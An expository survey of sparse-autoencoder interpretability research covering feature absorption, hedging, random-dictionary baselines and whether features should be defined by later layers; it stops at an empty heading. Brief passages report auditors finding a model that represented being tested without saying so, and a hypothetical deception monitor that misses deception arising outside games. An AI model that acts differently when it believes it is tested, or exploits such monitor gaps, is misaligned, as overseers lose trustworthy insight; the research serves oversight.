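# Whether a Neural Network's Later Computation Picks Out One Correct Set of Features

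## Two dictionaries that fit the same activations

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. Each layer updates that list, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token. The list at one layer for one input position is called an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, it has 768 entries.

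Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers stand for and how the network computes with them. Researchers first hoped that single neurons would serve as the units of such an account, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Much of the work since then has assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. On this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum

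$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M,$$

where each $a_i$ is the direction of one feature ("mentions tennis", say, or "describes a decisive victory") and the weight $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. A set of such directions is a dictionary.

The number of features $M$ can be far larger than the number of entries in the vector. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Since only a few features are present in any one input, slight overlaps between their directions do little harm. This arrangement, called superposition, means that the weights can't be found by inverting a matrix. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) relies on results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, which show that the weights can still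 be recovered if few of them are non-zero and no small group of directions is close to redundant.

That kind of recovery starts from a known dictionary. In practice researchers have to learn the dictionary as well, and their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active parts. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

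ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of $z$ is either silent or positive. One such entry, together with the encoder row that decides when it fires and the decoder column that it adds to the reconstruction, is a latent. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation vector has entries. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

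The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a substitute for the number of active latents (the L0), which gives no usable gradient for training. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. An SAE could shrink the penalty without making the code sparser by making every $z_i$ tiny and every decoder direction long, so designers commonly hold the decoder directions at length one. Variants called TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

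Both terms of this loss concern the activation vectors at one layer. The loss doesn't measure what later layers do with those vectors, though some researchers argue that this should define a feature. A small example shows how much the choice of dictionary under the standard loss depends on the sparsity term.

### A parent, a child and a merged latent

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Here $p$ represents a general "parent" feature such as "animal", and $c$ represents what a specific "child" feature such as "dog" adds to it. The parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent, so only three activation vectors occur.

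Compare two dictionaries for these data. The parent-plus-child dictionary is $\{p, c\}$. The merged dictionary is $\{p, m\}$, where $m = p + c$.

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation vector | Active in $\{p, c\}$ | Active in $\{p, m\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 75% | $0$ | none | none |
| Animal, but not a dog | 20% | $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Dog | 5% | $p + c$ | $p$ and $c$ | $m$ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, so only the sparsity term can separate them. The parent-plus-child dictionary has on average $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ active latents per input, and the merged one has $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. The L1 penalty also favors the merged dictionary, but by a smaller margin. The vector $m$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a latent with a unit-length direction along $m$ must fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$. This makes the merged dictionary's average penalty $0.20 + 0.05 \times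 \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the parent-plus-child dictionary. No exact dictionary can have a lower average L1 penalty than the merged one. By the triangle inequality, non-negative weights on unit-length directions must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and the merged dictionary reaches this minimum for all three vectors.

An ordinary encoder can produce the merged code. The parent latent takes the dot product of its input with $p - c$, and the merged latent takes the dot product with $c$. On a cat, the parent latent is 1 and the merged latent is 0. On a dog, the parent latent is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the merged latent is 1, so the merged latent alone supplies $p + c$.

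Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that a smooth path leads from one dictionary to the other. For any number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, let the encoder directions be $p - \delta c$ and $c$, and the decoder directions $p$ and $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$, while the sparsity penalty, with the percentages above, is $0.30 - 0.05\delta$. The proof does not normalize the decoder directions. Rescaling them to length one changes the penalty to $0.20 + 0.05\,(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2})$, which also falls all the way to $\delta = 1$. Gradient descent along this path therefore ends at the merged dictionary. Chanin and colleagues named this outcome feature absorption. The child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent latent looks like an animal detector but, for no apparent reason, does not fire on dogs.

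The result does not depend on the particular path. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any optimum of reconstruction plus L1 must satisfy, without assuming how the data arose. One condition is that no latent fires only while some other latent is active, which the child latent in $\{p, c\}$ violates. Dorrell concludes that an SAE's failure to show a hierarchy is poor evidence that the network lacks one, because the training objective would break up the hierarchy even if it existed.

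### What trained autoencoders learn

Chanin and colleagues checked the argument by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could fire only together with the common one, the SAE learned the merged dictionary for that pair and recovered the other two correctly.

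Absorption was only partial when the data were less regular. When the strength of the parent varied from input to input, the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but weakly (0.22 where the true value was 1), because a single merged latent cannot track two strengths. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. A TopK-style SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption, because merging two latents frees a slot for another feature under the cap on active latents.

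For a test on a real model, they needed a parent feature with an undisputed right answer, so they chose spelling. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and took most of the SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that model. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activation vectors, provided a reference direction for each letter.

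One SAE at layer 3 has a latent, number 6510, that appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. It doesn't fire on the word "short", but latent 1085 does, as it does on other spellings of that word. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction. Switching off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085, switching it off made no significant difference. Latent 1085 is thus an example in a real network of the merged latent $p + c$, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. The first-letter information still affects the output,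 but latent 1085 carries it instead of latent 6510.

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. They take the words for which the probe gets the letter right but none of the letter's own latents fire, and estimate each active latent's effect on the score (logit) of the right letter relative to the average wrong one. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe correctly classifies as having that letter. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data by hand, and the measure probably undercounts, since it misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction and words where the letter's own latents fire weakly. It also stops working after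 layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another position in the text. They still found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and it increased with both sparsity and dictionary size.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In feature splitting, which is related to absorption but milder, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Chanin and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem, since an analyst can find both latents and combine them. The gaps that absorption leaves are harder to spot because an analyst looking at the parent latent sees no pattern in them.

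Splitting raises the question of which SAE size is right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked information that the latent carries. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They sorted latents by cosine similarity, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2, because this predicted the effect fairly well.

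The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these latents to the smaller SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's other latents mostly represented the same information as the smaller SAE's, but more sparsely, and some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Two SAEs of equal size matched on 94% of their latents, so in these experiments size mattered much more than random differences between training runs.

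Latents that resemble several others at once suggest merging, which does not require a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent each coloured shape using two of them, while a larger one with nine can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent. To look for such compounds, they trained a second SAE, with 2,304 "meta-latents", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people and Germany, among others. About four meta-latents were active for each direction. Given only the explanations of the active ones, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

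This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are compounds, but weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the true parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it was also trained to be sparse, so the meta-latents could be compounds too.

Making the dictionary smaller does not solve the problem either. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent present in 25% of inputs and a child present in 5%, the same percentages as in the example of $p$ and $c$. The latent learned $p$ plus roughly a quarter of $c$, rather than $p$ alone. If we ignore the bias terms and the penalty, a latent pointing along $p$ misses $c$ on 5% of inputs and has an average squared error of 0.05. The best single direction is proportional to $p + 0.24c$, and its error is about 0.04.

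They call this hedging, and it has a different cause from absorption. When there are too few latents, the reconstruction term causes hedging by mixing the child's direction into both the encoder and the decoder of the parent latent. Absorption comes from the sparsity term when there are enough latents, and it adds a negative component of the child's direction to the parent's encoder without changing the parent's decoder. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in the narrower SAEs but never disappeared.

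*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces a popular remedy for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE. This method nests dictionaries of increasing size and sums their reconstruction errors, so the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the input on their own. If a parent latent didn't fire on dogs, the inner dictionary's error would rise, because it has no dog latent to fill the gap. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%. The improvement comes from an added assumption that general features belong in the inner dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found that these dictionaries show more hedging because they are narrow. Giving them less weight in the loss partly offset this.

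### A second meaning of "absorption"

Some newer work uses the word for nearly the opposite outcome. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, absorption means that several children (apple, banana, pear) collapse into one shared family direction (fruit), so that the parent survives and the children lose their latents. Their model gives each child the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the family direction, $r_i$ is the child's own perpendicular part and $\alpha$ is the size of that part. Suppose that $k$ children are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Coding every child separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using the family direction alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family direction is cheaper once

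$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With one child present at a time, the denominator is zero and the family direction never wins. The latent $v + \alpha r$ wins instead, and for $\alpha = 1$ this is the merged latent $p + c$. The two usages are therefore compatible, but a result about one implies little about the other.

The boundary matched all 30 artificial settings to within 15%, but this check mainly confirms the algebra because it compared the computed objective values of the two codes. Trained SAEs were close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, Zhang and colleagues' preregistered measure had the wrong sign. A measure they developed afterwards and then froze held up on word families that weren't used to develop it.

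### When a dictionary is canonical

Some ambiguity in a dictionary is harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of the directions is arbitrary, and that one can always double a direction's length and halve its weights. A set of features is therefore canonical if a stated criterion fixes it uniquely up to order and scale. Leask and colleagues also require canonical units to be complete and impossible to break down further.

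*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews a classical condition for unique codes. If every set of $2k$ directions in a dictionary is linearly independent, then no vector has two different codes with $k$ or fewer active latents. This makes the code unique for a given dictionary, but does not by itself determine the dictionary. For example, $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$ both satisfy the condition because each consists of linearly independent directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet conditions of this sort.

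If we require exact reconstruction with the fewest active latents, each non-zero vector in the example must be a multiple of a single latent, so the only possible latent directions are $p$ and $p + c$. This criterion therefore makes the merged dictionary canonical, but that dictionary doesn't suit anyone who wants a latent that fires on all animals, because it has none.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about sparsity. They proved that only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity can fit the activations exactly, apart from reorderings, if two conditions hold. The activation vectors must be sums of at most $K$ features from a well-behaved dictionary of that size, and every combination of $K$ features must occur with enough variety. The example breaks the second condition, because $c$ never occurs without $p$. For hierarchies, their approximate version of the result predicts that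 parent features lost to splitting should come back in still larger SAEs. They tested this on two text-embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. For place names, species and word prefixes, recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, recovery of the parent worsened and then improved as the SAEs grew.

This may be consistent with the loss calculation, because whether merging helps depends on how an SAE enforces sparsity. With a cap of two active latents per input, $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$ both fit, so merging gains nothing. Merging does help if the SAE penalizes every active latent, or if the cap is tight enough that other features compete for the slots. Peng and colleagues stress that their guarantee depends on an appropriate choice of sparsity, which the analyst makes.

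## Should features be defined by what later layers do with them?

An SAE trained on one layer's activation vectors would learn the same features even if later layers used those vectors in an entirely different way. Critics regard this as a basic flaw in any method that explains a layer's activations in isolation, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They argue that such methods find features of the activations rather than the features of the model that researchers want.

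Features of the activations are those that best account for the statistical structure of the vectors at a layer. One can make this precise by looking for the decomposition that describes the vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables used in its computations. The critics suggest drawing a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. The features of the model are then those that make this graph simplest, with few edges and separate modules for circuits that do different things.

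These definitions can give different results for the parent feature $p$ and the child feature $c$. Recording whether a latent fires takes $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits on average, where $q$ is the share of inputs on which it fires. The total is 1.10 bits per input for $\{p, c\}$ and 1.01 bits for the merged dictionary $\{p, m\}$, whose parent latent fires less often. Merging therefore saves bits, but only if we record each latent separately. A code that used the dependence between the latents would need 0.99 bits per input for either dictionary.

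The edge count depends on the later components that take the activation vector as input. Suppose one neuron detects animals by taking the dot product with $p$, and another detects dogs by taking the dot product with $c$. With $\{p, c\}$, each neuron needs one edge. With $\{p, m\}$, the animal neuron needs edges from both latents because $m$ contains $p$, so the total rises from two to three. If the first neuron instead detects animals other than dogs, using $p - c$, then $\{p, c\}$ needs three edges and $\{p, m\}$ needs only two, because $p - c$ is perpendicular to $m$. Under this definition, the activations alone can't determine which dictionary is right.

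### Four cases where activations mislead

A small network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes a function of them. Every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as independent and makes no use of the curve. Its activations still trace out a version of the curve, because they are a function of the inputs. A researcher who studies them may conclude that the network has learned the curve. Real datasets contain far more regularities than a model has the capacity to learn, so explaining everything in the activations could be harder than explaining the model. Looking at a second layer does not necessarily help, because the curve appears in both layers if the computation between them only rotates the plane.

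The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a version of this for language models. In its example, a model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE is trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE will probably find latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its neutral tone, although nothing in its training would have led the model to reserve a direction for either. The post proposes that if latents are features of the model, a researcher given five real ones and five invented ones with similar properties should be able to identify the real ones from the model, without the dataset.

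Suppose the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve well by assigning each latent to a short segment. This happens in GPT-2 Small, where an SAE trained on the input to the first layer learns such latents for a token's position in the text. Now suppose that later layers instead use 100 directions, which approximate most of the curve only roughly but a few crucial segments very closely. The 500 latents would then approximate most of the curve more accurately, but they would be the wrong units for describing the computation. We can't tell which segments are crucial from the activations alone, because that depends on what the later layers compute.

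The same problem arises with coloured shapes, which Leask and colleagues use to illustrate merging. Suppose there are only two colours and two shapes, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will still learn the four combinations, such as "blue square", because they are sparser than the separate parts. Adjusting the sparsity penalty doesn't change this, because the combinations don't reduce accuracy. A researcher could build the two-by-two structure into the SAE, but would have to know about it beforehand.

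SAEs don't always learn combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary of combinations needs 10,000 latents and a dictionary of separate parts needs only 200, so an SAE with a limited number of latents may well learn the parts separately. The critics accept this, but point out that the SAE's features would still depend on how many latents they require, and that the later layers might be using the combinations.

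The same problem could arise on a larger scale. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half converts the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers specify. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though the drawing procedure doesn't use these categories. Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model performs a huge number of tasks, but only a few at a time. They argue that an SAE covering all of them would have too few latents to give every animal its own, and might represent the fifty numbers instead.

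**Ten neurons that compute a square.** A layer of ten neurons takes a number $x$, and the next layer adds up their outputs with weights $w_i$ to approximate its square:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x + b_i) \approx x^2.$$

The ten neuron outputs form an activation vector, and the next layer uses only its component along $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{10})$, so the nine directions perpendicular to $w$ have no effect on the result. PCA or an SAE applied to the activation vectors will return several directions, but probably not $w$, because $w$ comes from the next layer's weights, which neither method uses.

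In a two-neuron example, the neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer adds them to get the absolute value of $x$. The sparsest exact dictionary has one latent for each neuron, since only one neuron is active at a time. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, PCA's first component is the difference between the neurons, which equals $x$, and its second is their sum. The next layer uses only the sum.

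In these small networks, one can read $w$ off the weights. This gets much harder with superposition. For example, if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, then each neuron helps compute twenty functions on average. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace, which overlaps with many others, and perhaps only one direction in each subspace matters. Latents for the unused directions could look quite meaningful, because they would fire on inputs related to some function. A researcher might notice a problem only after finding that these latents interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

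In the examples of the ignored curve and the nine unused directions, the activations contain something that later layers don't use at all. In the colour and parent-and-child examples, later layers may use all the information, and the question is how to divide it into features. Most of the available evidence concerns whether the network uses something, rather than how to divide up what it uses.

### Evidence from random baselines

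If SAEs found a model's features, we would expect them to do much better than dictionaries with random parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on real and artificial activations.

Each artificial activation vector was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs were given the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all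 of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with a largely wrong dictionary, even when a correct one exists and the features occur independently.

No such answer key exists for a real model, so they compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds whose training they restricted. The first kind kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second kept its encoder directions fixed in the same way. In the third, "soft-frozen" kind, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

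| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of one latent at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability. One language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it, and another used that description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were about 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

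Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. In their own significance tests, trained SAEs beat the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with some feature of the model, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Strikingly, they still detect concepts almost as well, but with 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

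The editing score matters most here because it involves the later layers. For a statement like "Paris is in France", the test replaces some of the latents' values for Paris with those for Tokyo. It then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one, so an evaluation can include the model's later computation and still fail to distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

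A more extreme control is to randomize the model itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. An untrained network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry structure from the data, as in the curve example. The paper recommends testing any explanation against explicit alternatives.

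### Features that depend on the later mapping

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define a feature partly by how later layers use it. The network must extract a common representation for inputs that share some characteristic, and this representation must influence what the network does afterwards. If it does not, they call the feature spurious. They argue that two characteristics must form linear directions in a ReLU network's activations to count as distinct features, but that this is not sufficient, because a later layer could have zero weights for the directions that separate them, and the distinction would then disappear.

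They therefore propose looking for directions among vectors they call centroids. For a part of the network $f$ and an input $x$, the centroid is

$$\mu(x) = J(x)^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output of $f$ changes with each input, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Each entry of the centroid gives the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes with one entry of the input. Researchers can then apply the usual tools, including SAEs and probes, to centroids instead of activations. Extracting them takes about 10–15% longer.

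To test this, Walker and colleagues gave each picture of clothing in the FashionMNIST dataset one of ten colours, then trained networks to classify the clothing. In some versions the colour predicted the type of clothing, and in others it was random. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when it was irrelevant to the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant. This is fairly direct evidence that activations retain information a network doesn't need, and that taking account of the later mapping can filter it out.

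Centroids can miss information that later layers use. If $f$ is linear, its Jacobian is the same for every input, and so is the centroid. If such an $f$ responds to $p$, its centroid is the same for a cat as for a chair, even though its output depends on the difference. Summing over outputs can also hide an effect that raises one output and lowers another by the same amount. The colour test concerns whether the network needs a piece of information, so it can't determine whether a network that uses both "animal" and "dog" has the parent-plus-child dictionary or the merged one.

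### The case for studying activations

The vectors at one layer, taken over all positions in the text, contain all the information about the input that later layers can use, so they are a natural place to look for what the model represents, even if they also contain irrelevant information. Training also pushes a language model to use most of the regularities that help predict text, so a pattern in its activations will often be one that it uses. Researchers can test whether a latent is irrelevant by removing its direction and seeing whether the output changes.

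The division of information into features may matter less than the critics think. If a dictionary has latents for "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", and a later neuron is excited equally by the two red latents but not by the blue ones, a researcher who examines all four can tell that the neuron responds to red. On this view, "red square" and "red" plus "square" express the same content, and both are accurate descriptions. The network doesn't work with English concepts, so researchers have to translate, and a translation can be correct without preserving the structure of the original. Several translations at different levels of detail can also be useful. A dictionary that shows that a model represents colours and shapes would be a great advance over a list of uninterpreted numbers.

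Another reason to start from data and activations is practical. Someone who knows all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be harmless for one set of inputs and dangerous for another.

The critics answer that this defence would equally justify using raw neurons. The neurons' outputs represent the activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some linear combination of them. They also contain the right information, divided up differently from the way the model uses it. Researchers trained SAEs to find a better division. If they now have to examine later layers to work out which latents belong together, the SAE hasn't solved the problem it was trained to solve. The critics also doubt that removing a direction is enough to identify a feature, since removing a nearby direction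 would have much the same effect.

This reply works against the claim that any complete description will do. It is weaker against someone who values SAE latents because people can understand them, as long as people can't understand neurons equally well. Cammarata (2026) disputes that condition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are understandable, even in very large models. If so, the comparison with raw neurons is less damaging than the critics intended, but there is also less need for SAEs.

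The critics concede that they have no conclusive argument. Their examples show that an analysis of activations can go wrong, but not how often it does in real language models. The critics also doubt that existing methods that use later layers, at least in their standard forms, can handle all the examples.

### Doing without a canonical set of features

Some researchers consider SAEs useful for describing and steering activations but do not claim that the latents are the model's own units. Leask and colleagues' evidence against canonical units is not an objection to this position. For someone who wants to detect harmful requests, for instance, a dictionary is good enough if it helps to do that.

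Two leading interpretability teams have moved toward practical goals of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems in AI safety and measuring progress by results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what happens in a model at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often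 depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

Some of this work can be done without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Researchers can read in a description that an animal is a dog without deciding whether "animal" and "dog" are separate latents. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. However, the training objective is still to reconstruct activations, so a description may include information that the model never uses. The auditors also checked their findings with other methods.

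Which features a model uses can matter in practice. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE finds a latent for strategic deception in a model that plays games such as Risk. The model's deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, and the instances in these games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor based on the deception latent would work well on the games but miss deception that came from the broader feature in other settings. Researchers could discover the problem by testing the monitor in those settings if they had examples of deception from them. If they had known which feature the model was using, they could have built the monitor on that feature from the start.

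## Why later layers cannot tell apart dictionaries that rebuild the same activations

One response to the critics is to keep the SAE but train it to preserve what later layers compute as well as the activation vector itself. This does not settle the choice between $\{p, c\}$ and $\{p, m\}$, because if two dictionaries rebuild the same vectors, later layers receive the same input from both and compute the same thing.

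### The same vector in two codes

Write a dictionary's directions as the columns of a matrix $D$ and the latents' activations as a list $z$, so that $x = Dz$. Now take any invertible square matrix $M$ with one row per latent, and define a second dictionary and code by

$$D' = DM, \qquad z' = M^{-1}z.$$

Then $D'z' = DMM^{-1}z = Dz = x$, so the new dictionary rebuilds the same vector. To get from the parent-plus-child dictionary to the merged one, take

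$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $DM$ are $p$ and $p + c = m$. A cat has the code $(1, 0)$ in both dictionaries, but a dog's code changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$.

Call any later component that takes $x$ as input a reader. The simplest kind is linear and computes $w \cdot x$ for some fixed vector $w$. Suppose that $w \cdot p = 2$ and $w \cdot c = 3$. On a cat, the output is 2. On a dog, the parent-plus-child dictionary describes the output as a contribution of 2 from "animal" and 3 from "dog", whereas the merged dictionary describes it as a single contribution of 5, because $w \cdot m = 5$. The output is 5 in both cases. The same holds for any $M$, because the change in the reader's weights on the latents cancels the change in the code:

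$$w^{\top}x = (w^{\top}D)\,z = (w^{\top}DM)(M^{-1}z).$$

### Any later function

Readers in a real network are mostly nonlinear, but this makes no difference. Let $f$ be everything the network does after the layer in question, including its attention heads, neurons and final prediction. Since $f$ receives only $x$,

$$f(Dz) = f(x) = f(D'z').$$

This argument doesn't need a matrix $M$ either. In the earlier example of two colours and two shapes, suppose the four colour and shape directions are linearly independent. They span four dimensions, but their combinations span only three, so no invertible matrix turns the dictionary of separate parts into the dictionary of combinations. Later layers still can't tell the two dictionaries apart, because both rebuild the activations for every coloured shape.

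Now consider a training objective of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = R(\hat{x}) + \lambda\,S(z),$$

where $R$ is any loss computed from the reconstruction and $S$ is the sparsity penalty. $R$ might compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after someone inserts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, or compare the activations at every later layer. Two dictionaries that rebuild $x$ exactly have the same $R$, so $S$ decides between them. In the example it favours the merged dictionary.

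Gradient descent has the same problem. Chanin and colleagues' path from one dictionary to the other keeps the reconstruction perfect at every step, so $R$ is constant along it and only the sparsity penalty changes. Giving $R$ more weight doesn't help, because its slope along the path is still zero.

### What sparsity and non-negativity rule out

Most invertible matrices give dictionaries that no SAE would learn. For instance, rotating the example by 45 degrees gives the directions $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$. These rebuild all three vectors with non-negative weights, but every cat needs two active latents. The average number of active latents rises from 0.30 to $2 \times 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45$, so a sparsity penalty rules out this dictionary but not the merged one.

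Non-negativity would rule out the merged dictionary if the child could occur without its parent. Since $c = m - p$, the child alone would have the merged code $(-1, 1)$, and a ReLU latent can't have a negative activation. The same problem would arise if a dog's component along $c$ were ever larger than its component along $p$. Neither happens in the example. Non-negative combinations of $p$ and $c$ fill a quarter of the plane, but the data stay within the 45-degree wedge between $p$ and $p + c$, whose edges are the merged dictionary's directions.

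These constraints make the dictionary canonical when features vary freely. If both dictionaries' codes could take every combination of non-negative values, neither $M$ nor $M^{-1}$ could contain a negative entry, and the only matrices with this property reorder and rescale the latents. This argument fails in a hierarchy because the child never varies without the parent.

### Separate, split and merged latents

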